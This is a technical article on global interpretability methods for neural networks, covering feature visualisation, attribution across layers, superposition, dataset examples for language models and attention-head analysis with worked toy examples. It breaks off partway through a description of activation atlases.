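# Global interpretability methods for neural networks: feature visualisation and attribution across layers

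## Explaining one output and explaining a whole network

Global interpretability methods describe what a trained neural network does across many inputs, whereas a local explanation accounts for one output on one input, such as why a classifier labelled a particular photograph a fish. The two main families of global methods are feature visualisation, which shows what a part of the network responds to, and attribution across layers, which measures how much one part influences another. Researchers usually draw these influences as a graph.

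### A network small enough to write out

A neural network transforms numbers in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's output for a given input is called its activation.

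Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the data, so nobody chooses the weights by hand or knows in advance what they will compute. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares them to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which determine everything the program does but are very hard to read.

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 3, two neurons and one output:

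h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 − 1)
y = 3h1 − h2

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Part of y from h1 | Part of y from h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

At (2, 1) the output is 9, all from h1, and at (1, 3) it is −2, all from h2. Both are correct local explanations, but the first doesn't show that h2 lowers the output, because h2 is zero at (2, 1) and its negative weight to y has no effect there. The three formulas include that weight whatever the input. The input (2, 1) is also not typical, since h1 is active alone on about 31 per cent of the square of possible inputs, h2 alone on 22 per cent, and both together on 44 per cent.

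### Image networks and transformers

Much of the early work concerns convolutional image networks. A convolutional layer applies a small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position of the image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of activations showing where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to these maps. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual picture, in which early layers detect edges and textures and later ones detect parts and whole objects, such as faces. Its example is InceptionV1, which recurs throughout this literature. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and puts the right class among its top five guesses 89.5 per cent of the time. In the toy network a single weight connects h1 to y, but here a grid of weights connects one channel to another, which makes it harder to tell how one affects the other.

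Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and predicts the next token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe that vector as the start of a residual stream: every layer reads from the running vector and adds its own result to it. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token separately, and the classic version has the same form as the toy network: weighted sums, a nonlinear function, then weighted sums again. If r₀ is the starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention and MLP layers at depth k add, then the stream after L such steps is

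r_L = r₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (a_L + m_L).

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum as one reason transformers suit analysis of their internals. A researcher can ask what each layer contributed to the final vector, which the model uses to compute its scores for the next token.

A "unit" is any single part of a network whose activity a researcher studies. It may be a neuron, a channel, or a learned feature. Learned features belong to a second, sparse model that researchers train to imitate part of the network and then study in place of the network's neurons.

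### How much a global explanation covers

*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a simple model that approximates the network well on some region of its inputs. The region is a small ball around one input for a local explanation, and the whole region relevant to the task for a global one. The formula 6x1 − 3x2 works well as a local explanation of the toy network near (2, 1). Within a small distance r of that point, its error is at most r, and the only source of error is that h2 switches on as soon as x2 passes 1. The formula fails as a global explanation over the whole square. At (0, 3), for example, it gives −9, while the network outputs −2.

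A global account of the same kind needs four formulas, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons:

- only h1 active: y = 6x1 − 3x2
- only h2 active: y = 1 − x2
- both active: y = 6x1 − 4x2 + 1
- neither active: y = 0

With n such neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, so nobody explains a real network this way. Researchers instead choose a level at which to explain it.

Global explanations can cover, from smallest to largest, a unit, a layer, a class or behaviour, or the whole network. An explanation of a unit describes what a channel responds to on any image. At the class level, Hohman and colleagues combined the activity of InceptionV1 over many pictures of tench, a yellow-brown fish, and found that the classification depends in part on a channel for hands holding fish. An explanation of one picture can easily miss such a pattern, or make a coincidence in that picture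 look like one. For language models, Barez and colleagues describe a line of work that defines a behaviour by a set of prompts that call for it, then searches for the smallest group of components that reproduces the model's performance on those prompts.

The term "global" is used in different ways. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) call explanations of classes and concepts "semi-local" and keep "global" for neurons and entire models. Here, whether an explanation is global depends on the range of inputs it covers, not on how much of the network it describes. A description of one neuron is therefore global if it holds for every input, while a graph of thousands of units is local if it traces a single prompt. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) make this distinction for language models, separating graphs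 that explain a specific example from an analysis that would support reasoning about the model more broadly.

One way to explain a whole network is to group explanations of many single outputs. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, tried this on artificial data with a known answer. Of two input features, A and B, only A predicted the label in half the cases, and only B did in the other half. They trained a small network, computed how much each feature mattered to each of 2,000 test predictions, and clustered the results. One cluster held 953 cases and gave A a weight of 0.93, and the other held 1,047 and gave B a weight of 0.95. Averaging over all the cases would have given each feature about half the weight, which is not true of any of them. However, the method takes absolute values before it compares explanations, so on the toy network it could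 show that h2 matters but not that h2 lowers the output.

### Attribution and feature visualisation

An attribution is a number that measures how much one part of the input or network contributed to another part, or to the output. In the toy network at (2, 1), the attribution from h1 to y is 9. Because h1 = 2·2 − 1, this 9 splits into 12 from x1 and −3 from x2.

Other definitions of attribution give different numbers. The gradient, which measures how fast y changes as x1 increases, is 6, whereas the contribution of x1 was 12. Both are correct, since the gradient measures sensitivity and the contribution measures a share of the total. Barez and colleagues warn that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Differences in definition are one source of this disagreement.

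Attribution from inputs to output, the kind behind most heatmaps, shows which pixels or words mattered but not what happened in between. To see that, researchers also compute attributions between hidden layers, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* does for image networks. The chain from x1 to h1 to y is a very small example. The weight from h1 to y is 3 on every input, while the attribution, 3h1, is 9 at (2, 1) and 0 at (1, 3), a difference that matters a good deal in larger networks. Unlike weights, which are already global, attributions become global only when someone combines them over many inputs.

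Feature visualisation aims to find out what a unit in the network responds to. Researchers either optimise an artificial input until it strongly activates the unit, which for an image network produces a feature image, or collect the real inputs that activate it most, called dataset examples. *Feature Visualization* (2017) applies the idea to a neuron at one position, a channel, a whole layer or the score for a class.

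In the toy network, the input within the square that maximises h1 is (3, 0), where h1 reaches 6. This "feature image" correctly shows that h1 responds to a large x1 and a small x2. Suppose the only data are (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 2) and (0, 1). The strongest dataset example is (3, 2), with an activation of 4. A reader might well conclude from it that h1 responds when both inputs are large, although x2 lowers h1. *Feature Visualization* argues for optimisation mainly because it separates what causes an activation from what merely tends to accompany the cause. However, the optimised input (3, 0) may be unlike anything in the data. For h2, every point with x2 = 3 gives the same maximum activation, so the value of x1 that the optimiser returns is arbitrary.

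Neither picture shows what the network does with the neuron, since the point (3, 0) looks the same whether h1 raises or lowers y. Attribution gives the sign and size of h1's contribution but doesn't show what h1 responds to. Combining feature visualisation with attribution produces an attribution graph, whose nodes are units and whose edges are attributions between them.

### Units that respond to several things

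A graph of this kind is easiest to read if each unit responds to one thing, but often a unit responds to several. *Feature Visualization* includes a neuron whose optimised images show cats, foxes and cars. A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic. The definition says "apparently" because a person judges whether the things are related, and the network may use a coherent category that people have no name for.

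One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, so if there are more than d concepts, some directions must overlap. This causes interference, in which the presence of one concept looks like the slight presence of others.

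Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with two concepts and a single number to store them in. Each concept, f1 or f2, is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The network stores n = f1 − f2. Then ReLU(n) recovers f1 and ReLU(−n) recovers f2, except when both are present, because n is then 0 and both seem absent. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error over the two concepts is 2p². Storing f1 alone and always treating f2 as absent gives an error of p. Storing both therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, for example, the error is 0.005 rather than 0.05.

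Small trained networks do learn arrangements like this. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a network to store five concepts in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important concepts when the concepts were often present, but stored more of them, in overlapping directions, when they were rare. The researchers caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from this result.

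Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Suppose two neurons output (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, where a and b are the strengths of two unrelated concepts. Each neuron responds to both concepts, but the concepts lie at right angles and do not interfere, so adding the two outputs and dividing by √2 recovers a exactly. Finding many polysemantic neurons therefore does not show that superposition produced them. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models "a hypothesis, not an established fact".

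It is also unclear how poorly neurons work as units of explanation. Many researchers have turned to learned features because they expect neurons to be too mixed to explain. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of one popular kind of sparse model do.

### Kinds of evidence

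An explanation can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so it matters what a given piece of evidence tests. Shi and colleagues separate six claims that a researcher might make about a concept in a network:

1. The activations carry some information about it.
2. A decoder of a stated type can read its value accurately.
3. The method has found the actual direction that represents it.
4. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction leaves the network's behaviour intact.
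5. Changing the concept's strength changes behaviour by the claimed route.
6. The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used in building it.

The last claim comes closest to what researchers mean by faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the mechanism the network uses and not only its outputs. In the toy network, an explanation can match the outputs and still leave out part of the mechanism. The formula y = 3h1 gives exactly the right answer on every input with x2 at or below 1, but it omits h2.

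Perturbation tests address the mechanism more directly. A researcher changes a unit's activation and checks whether later activity changes as the explanation predicts. At (2, 1), setting h1 to zero should take the output from 9 to 0, and setting h2 to zero should not change it. Both predictions hold. At (1, 3), setting h2 to zero raises the output from −2 to 0. But each test covers only the inputs and changes that the researcher tried.

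Proofs cover every network that meets their assumptions, but they don't establish whether trained networks do. Experiments with people measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what a unit or a network will do. A crude summary might do this quite well even when a vivid but wrong picture does not. Surveys score large samples of units, so they can show how common a property is if the score really measures that property.

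Case studies can show that a method can find a particular mechanism, but they give a success rate only if the researchers also count failed attempts. Using the method for a practical job, such as auditing or debugging, tests whether it helps with that job, and the fair comparison is with the same people working without it. A partial explanation may pass this test easily if it happens to cover the part of the network that contains the fault.

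## How feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to

Activation maximisation, the usual way to produce a feature image, keeps a trained network's weights fixed and adjusts the input until a chosen unit's activation is as high as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, stated the problem as finding

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ,

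where h(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and ρ fixes the overall size of the input. Without some limit of this kind, a larger input would often give a larger activation and the search would never end. The procedure is:

1. Choose an objective, which is the number to maximise.
2. Fill the input with random noise.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel of the input.
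4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the objective, and rescale the input to size ρ.
5. Repeat until the objective stops rising.

For h1 in the toy network, the gradient is (2, −1) wherever the neuron is active. Starting at (1, 1) with a step size of 0.5, and staying within the square of possible inputs, the search moves to (2, 0.5) and then to (3, 0), while the activation rises from 1 to 3.5 to 6. Starting at (0.5, 2), the search never moves, because the neuron is inactive there and the gradient is zero. The same is true of starting points in a quarter of the square. Erhan and colleagues avoided this problem by maximising the sum that enters the nonlinear function.

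Limiting the input's size does not keep it realistic. If the only constraint is that the input has length 3, the best input for h1 is about (2.68, −1.34), which lies outside the square. Erhan and colleagues accepted such values because forcing pixels into their normal range gave worse results on handwritten digits.

In tests on small networks trained on digits or patches of photographs, most of the nine random starts for each unit led to roughly the same pattern, and most patterns activated their own unit more than the others. Images from different starts can still vary in how easy they are to interpret. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a region that responds to faces, the runs consistently gave face-like images, but the image with the highest activation was not the clearest face.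 The paper recommends choosing among restarts by eye, but a researcher may then prefer the image that fits an expectation.

### Choosing the objective

| Target | Number to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | The sum of the channel's activations over all positions |
| Layer | The sum of the squares of all activations in the layer |
| Class | The class's score before the softmax |

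Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel objective. This objective counts every position equally, so an image that repeats a pattern many times scores higher than one that contains it once. Researchers can also minimise a unit's value before the nonlinear function. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes an InceptionV1 unit whose value is highest for wheels and strongly negative for something with eyes.

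A classifier gives each class c a score S_c, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(S_c) by the sum of exp(S) over all classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised S_c − λ‖I‖², where I is the image and λ sets the penalty on its norm. They used the score rather than the probability because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. With scores of 2, 1 and 1, for example, the first class has a probability of 0.58, and lowering the other two scores to −1 raises it to 0.91. *Feature Visualization* also reports that maximising scores gave better images, but suggests another possible reason, that the softmax makes the optimisation harder.

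### Why the plain version produces noise

On a modern image network, the procedure above produces an image dominated by high-frequency patterns, which are fine details that change from one pixel to the next. The unit responds strongly to these patterns, but they do not occur in photographs. Longer optimisation tends to reveal some of what the unit detects in real images, though it is still heavily obscured by noise.

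Fine, high-frequency patterns in feature visualisations come partly from the way networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. For example, when a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter, and the pixels in between fall under one. If all the filter's weights are 1 and the objective adds up its outputs, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. Each step of the optimiser therefore adds fine stripes, whatever the unit detects. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, has a similar effect because it passes the gradient to one position in the window and gives the rest zero. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) found more high-frequency power in gradients from max-pooling than in those from average-pooling.

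This is probably only part of the explanation. *Feature Visualization* also connects the noise with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to produce a wrong output, often by changes too small for a person to notice.

### The remedies and what they cost

*Feature Visualization* arranges the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image, on a spectrum from unregularised optimisation to a search through real data. Stronger constraints make the image more realistic, but also more likely to include things that merely accompany what the unit responds to.

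Frequency penalties are the most direct way to suppress high-frequency noise. One version, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and another blurs the image at every step. Both also suppress edges, which are high-frequency patterns that many units detect. A bilateral filter reduces this problem somewhat because it smooths an image while preserving its edges. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski and colleagues combined several regularisers and obtained clearer images for every layer.

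Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. A stripe one pixel wide rarely survives them. The transformations also weaken the activation. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues measured this effect on FlexiViT, a transformer for images. Removing the transformations from the 2017 method raised the class score from 3.2 to 12.4 but made the images less like photographs of the class.

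A learned prior is a second model, trained on real images, that keeps the result realistic. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used an image generator as the prior. They optimised the generator's input instead of the pixels, so the search could only reach images that the generator can make. The results look almost real, but if the image for a unit contains a complete dog, it may be impossible to tell whether the unit responds to the whole dog or only to an ear, with the generator adding the rest.

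The fourth remedy changes the coordinates the optimiser uses. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate between neighbouring pixels. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the broad waves are much stronger. The 2017 method optimises a number z for each wave and multiplies it by a scale w, which is larger for broad waves. Under plain gradient ascent, each wave's strength changes in proportion to w². If a broad wave has ten times the scale of a fine one, its strength changes a hundred times as fast for the same gradient. The method also separates the colour channels, because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs.

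This change of coordinates, a form of preconditioning, doesn't rule out any image. Fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pushing towards them, so the result depends on when the researcher stops the optimisation. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different image. The paper's images combine the Fourier basis with transformations. Each image took 2,560 steps. At every step, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

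Researchers still use optimised images together with real ones. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) optimises images in a Fourier basis for learned features rather than channels, and also shows the 20 real images that activate each feature most.

### Several images for one unit

A single optimised image may show only one of the things a unit responds to. In InceptionV1, the image for unit 143 in layer mixed4a contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. *Feature Visualization* corrected this reading by optimising several images together and rewarding differences between them.

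To compare images, the method uses a Gram matrix, which records how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ over positions of (activation of channel i × activation of channel j).

If G_a and G_b are the matrices for images a and b, written out as long vectors, the diversity term is

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖).

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two matrices are proportional. Suppose a layer has two channels and two positions. In image a, both channels have an activation of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so all four entries of G are 1. In image b, each channel has its activation of 1 at a different position, so G has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The similarity is 2/(2√2), or about 0.71. If image b were image a with its content moved to the second position, the similarity would be 1, so the optimiser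 can't reduce the similarity by moving the same pattern around.

With this term, some of the images for unit 143 had no eyes and one had upward curves, but all of them had the texture of fur. The dataset examples were consistent with the new reading, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

The diversity term can also introduce differences unrelated to the unit, such as stray eyes. For a unit that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball but did not separate them cleanly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) used the same general idea to study invariance. They searched for batches of images that all activate a unit strongly but differ as much as possible, so that the differences show what the unit ignores.

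### Magnitude-constrained optimisation for deeper networks

The 2017 method worked on InceptionV1 and on VGG, another early convolutional network, but it fails on many later networks, however many transformations researchers add. To find out why, Fel and colleagues optimised images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each wave across them. The images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do, a problem that did not appear with VGG, so scaling up the broad waves was no longer enough.

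Their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, makes the excess impossible. Every wave in an image has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its peaks fall. Edges and shapes appear where the peaks of many waves line up, and people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

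φ* = argmax of the expected objective for the image F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels and the expectation is over random transformations. Two transformations are enough, cropping and added noise, and the search takes 256 steps. The program also averages the gradients from all the steps, at no extra cost, to make a mask that hides the parts of the image that mattered least.

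Fel and colleagues tested their images on six other classifiers. For images made from a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, the classifiers chose the intended class between 82 and 97 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 64 per cent for the 2017 method. This is good evidence that the images resemble their classes, but weaker evidence about the network under study, since a recognisable picture can still leave out what the network relies on. Fel and colleagues also note that a network may depend on a spurious pattern that does not fit the normal spectrum of photographs, in which case a faithful image would have to break the constraint.

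### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods mostly move further towards real data. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does not maximise activation. It collects real reference images for a class or unit and optimises a new image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution. The method sorts each channel's activations in both images and penalises the squared differences. Suppose a channel has the activations 9, 1, 0, 0 across a reference image and 9, 9, 9, 0 across the generated one. The maximum is the same, but the mean squared difference is 36.25, so the penalty discourages repeated copies of a feature.

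Görgün and colleagues tested their class images on CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. The table gives the percentage of images that CLIP classified correctly.

| Images | From ResNet50 | From the vision transformer ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Fourier method | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| VITAL | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | 69.1 | 64.8 |

For the transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs. But VITAL copies statistics from photographs of the class, so the score partly measures how well it copies them. It can also copy things that are common in the reference images but irrelevant to the unit, such as the grass behind a bird. To limit this for hidden units, Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its attribution, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit.

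Other work uses diffusion models, which generate realistic images by removing noise step by step. In *DEXTER* (2025), Carnemolla and colleagues optimise a text prompt for a diffusion model until the resulting images activate the target. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that such a search can reach only what a prompt can express, whereas many learned features have no short verbal description. Their own method, EnergyDPS, steers the diffusion process with the gradient of the unit's activation. It aims to draw images from the distribution

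q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x)),

where p(x) is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly to favour active images.

At the four data points from the previous section, (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 2) and (0, 1), the activations of h1 are 3, 0, 4 and 0. If the points are equally common and β is 0.5, the formula gives them probabilities of 32, 7, 53 and 7 per cent. At β = 0 each has a probability of 25 per cent, and as β grows, the probability of (3, 2) approaches 100 per cent. A fixed threshold behaves less smoothly. Requiring an activation above 2.5 keeps two points, while requiring one above 3.5 keeps only (3, 2) and removes the evidence that the activation can also be high when x2 = 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for the same average activation, their distribution stays at least as close to natural images as one made with a threshold.

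The test of EnergyDPS used 100 features learned from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people scored how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The raters did not score dataset examples, so the test does not show an advantage over looking at real images. Like other methods that use a learned prior, EnergyDPS may hide a pattern that the model uses but that does not look natural.

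*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies one activation maximisation procedure, without references, to hidden layers and output units of both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

None of these results establishes that people learn more from the images, or that networks process them like photographs; those questions need different experiments.

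### Dataset examples and text

Dataset examples are simpler to obtain, since a program only has to run the network on a large set of inputs and record the unit's activation on each one. They are always realistic and often varied, and they can cover moderate activations, which optimisation usually skips. Their weakness, as in the toy network, is that they may not separate correlated features. If the top images for a channel all show a dog with a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both. Erhan and colleagues added that it is difficult to decide how many examples to keep and to work out what they have in common.

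For language models, dataset examples are the standard method, mainly because text consists of discrete tokens, which an optimiser can't adjust gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. Early attempts instead optimised the vector that represents each token. The result generally matched no real token, and replacing it with the nearest one could lose most of the activation.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, search over tokens instead. The gradient suggests which replacements might help, and the program tries a sample of them and keeps the best. Activation alone leads to gibberish, much as it leads to noise in images, so they maximise

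L(t) = f(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of the tokens in t),

where f(t) is the unit's activation on prompt t, and the cross-entropy is high when a language model gives the tokens low probability. No single value of λ suits every unit. The program therefore keeps eight prompts with different values and returns a range from fluent text with a lower activation to odd text with a higher one.

One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example". The search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and even more strongly to combinations like "i.e. for example", both of which a dataset search would probably miss. The search was unreliable, though. Across 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many other prompts also gave activations of up to 5, so the top results describe only part of what the neuron responds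 to.

Another reason to prefer dataset examples is that they take less compute when there are many units to study. One pass through a dataset serves thousands of units, while optimisation starts again for each. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) report in *ADAPT* that runs took about 80 seconds per feature on one graphics processor. At that rate, ten thousand features would take more than nine days and ten million would take about 25 years. Optimisation can take less compute for a handful of units, or for an unusual combination of units that nobody has already searched for.

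ADAPT grows several starting prompts from likely continuations before swapping tokens. On features from the model Gemma 2 2B, it reached higher activations than earlier methods. *ContextBench* (Graham et al., 2025) provides a benchmark for such methods, with 102 features that differ in how often they are active and in the variety of text that activates them.

In a language model, the weights also show which output tokens a unit directly promotes. A unit that writes to the residual stream adds its activation a times a fixed direction d. If u is the vector that the model uses to compute a token's score, the unit's direct contribution to that score is a(u·d), ignoring the model's final rescaling. Ranking tokens by u·d gives the tokens the unit promotes most, without any search or data. This list describes the unit's effect on the output rather than what the unit responds to. It omits any effect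 that passes through later layers, so it is most useful for units near the output.

People cannot read dataset examples for millions of features, so researchers have a language model read them and write a short description of each unit. Network Dissection, an older method for image networks, compares the regions where a channel is most active with regions that people have labelled as "dog", "stripes" and so on. A description can fit the top examples and still be wrong about the unit, for the same reason that the dog and the tennis ball can mislead a person. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore tests each description by creating new inputs that contain the proposed concept and checking whether the neuron responds.

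### HeadVis and attention heads

A dataset example for a neuron can highlight one word, but an example for an attention head has to show pairs of words and what information passed between them. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head compares the current token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match. The score for each comparison is q·k, where q is a query vector for the current token and k is a key vector for the earlier token. The QK circuit computes this score, and the OV circuit determines what information the head copies.

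*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built for this purpose and released in May 2026. A user picks an attention head and sees the text on which it is most active, with the tokens it attends to. Anthropic's *headvis* code also plots the head's queries, keys and outputs in two dimensions, so that separate behaviours may appear as separate clusters. The tool can also explain a single attention score, which is based on the dot product of a query q and a key k. If q and k are each a sum of contributions from learned features, q·k expands into a sum over pairs of features, and the largest terms show which pairs caused the head to attend. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia.

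Luger and colleagues studied four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5. The easiest to explain was an induction head, a type that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. This one matched sounds instead of exact tokens. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copied the line break. The feature pairs showed an "ee" sound on both sides.

Earlier work had described another head as measuring the width of a line of text. On the full data, it also connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words that the model splits into several tokens. The three behaviours formed separate clusters. But when the researchers changed the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that was not apparent from the examples or the feature pairs.

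A third head was known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples contained such a question. It seems to retrieve whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant, whether that is an answer, a sentiment label or a speaker's name. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single general behaviour, but they are not fully convinced because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

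The researchers conclude from these cases and from earlier studies that a head's behaviour on the full data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. The line-width head supports this because it had additional, unrelated behaviours, and the answer-selection head because it had a broader version of its known behaviour. But four heads from one model cannot show how rare a match is, especially since the researchers selected them by hand and chose the line-width head partly because its behaviours separated so clearly.

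Examples from the data were not enough to explain the last head, which often attended between places and people with no obvious rule. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. This pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text, partly because the display shows tokens, while the head responds to information that earlier layers have placed at those tokens' positions. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

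## Combining feature images and attribution in image classifiers

Neither feature images nor attribution alone shows both what a unit responds to and whether it affected the network's decision. In the image classifier VGG-16, for instance, a large attribution from channel 274 to the class "dog" means little until feature images show that the channel responds to fur.

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), who give that example in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, also found a case where feature images alone would mislead. Several channels in a version of VGG-16 responded to buttons and keys, so a reader could reasonably take them for duplicates. But on a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons raised the score for "remote control", while a channel for keyboard layouts lowered it. On a photograph of a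 laptop, the effects on the score for "laptop" were almost the reverse.

### Labelling the units active in one image

The simplest combination is a semantic dictionary, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* demonstrates on InceptionV1. At each position in a photograph, the program sorts the channels by activation and shows each one's feature image. Many of these images resemble familiar things, such as floppy ears, dog snouts and fur. Labelling the channels with words would lose detail, because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear channels that seem to differ in how far the ears droop, how long they are and what surrounds them.

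The program estimates how much a unit contributed to a target, either a class score or a unit in a later layer, by multiplying the unit's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to that activation.

A layer can contain tens of thousands of activations, one for every channel at every position, so the display has to sum some of their attributions. Adding the attributions over channels gives a heat map, and adding them over positions gives a ranking of channels. Both sums can hide large effects. If a floppy-ear channel adds 3 to the labrador score at one position and another channel subtracts 3 there, the heat map is blank at that position. The ranking shows both effects but not where they occurred.

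Matrix factorisation offers a compromise. The program writes the activations as a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then approximates the table with a few groups of channels that tend to be active together. It allows no negative numbers, which seems to give more meaningful groups. Here is a small example:

| Position | Floppy ear | Fur | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
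| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. One combines floppy ears and fur in the ratio 2 to 1, and is twice as strong at position 2 as at position 1. The other contains only grass. In a real layer, a small number of groups always loses some information.

Groups found by factorising activations describe what the network detected. They could easily combine two channels that are active in the same places but push the class score in opposite directions. To explain what caused the decision, a researcher can factorise the attributions instead. Either way, the program must calculate new groups for each photograph, so the explanation remains local.

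The reliability of attributions depends partly on the distance between the layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* considers attribution reliable between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. Over longer distances, units can interact. Suppose y = ab, and both a and b rise from 0 to 1. If a rises first, y stays at 0 until b rises, so b seems to deserve all the credit. If b rises first, a gets the credit. Multiplying each final activation by its gradient gives each unit a credit of 1, for a total of 2, although y is only 1. The paper nevertheless reports that attribution between high-level features and the output is fairly consistent, but it bases this on experience rather than measurement.

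### Activation atlases

Researchers who want to see everything a layer detects can't inspect a million photographs one at a time. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, summarise the photographs in a single map:

1. Run one million training images through InceptionV1. For each image, record the activations of all the channels in one layer at one random position.
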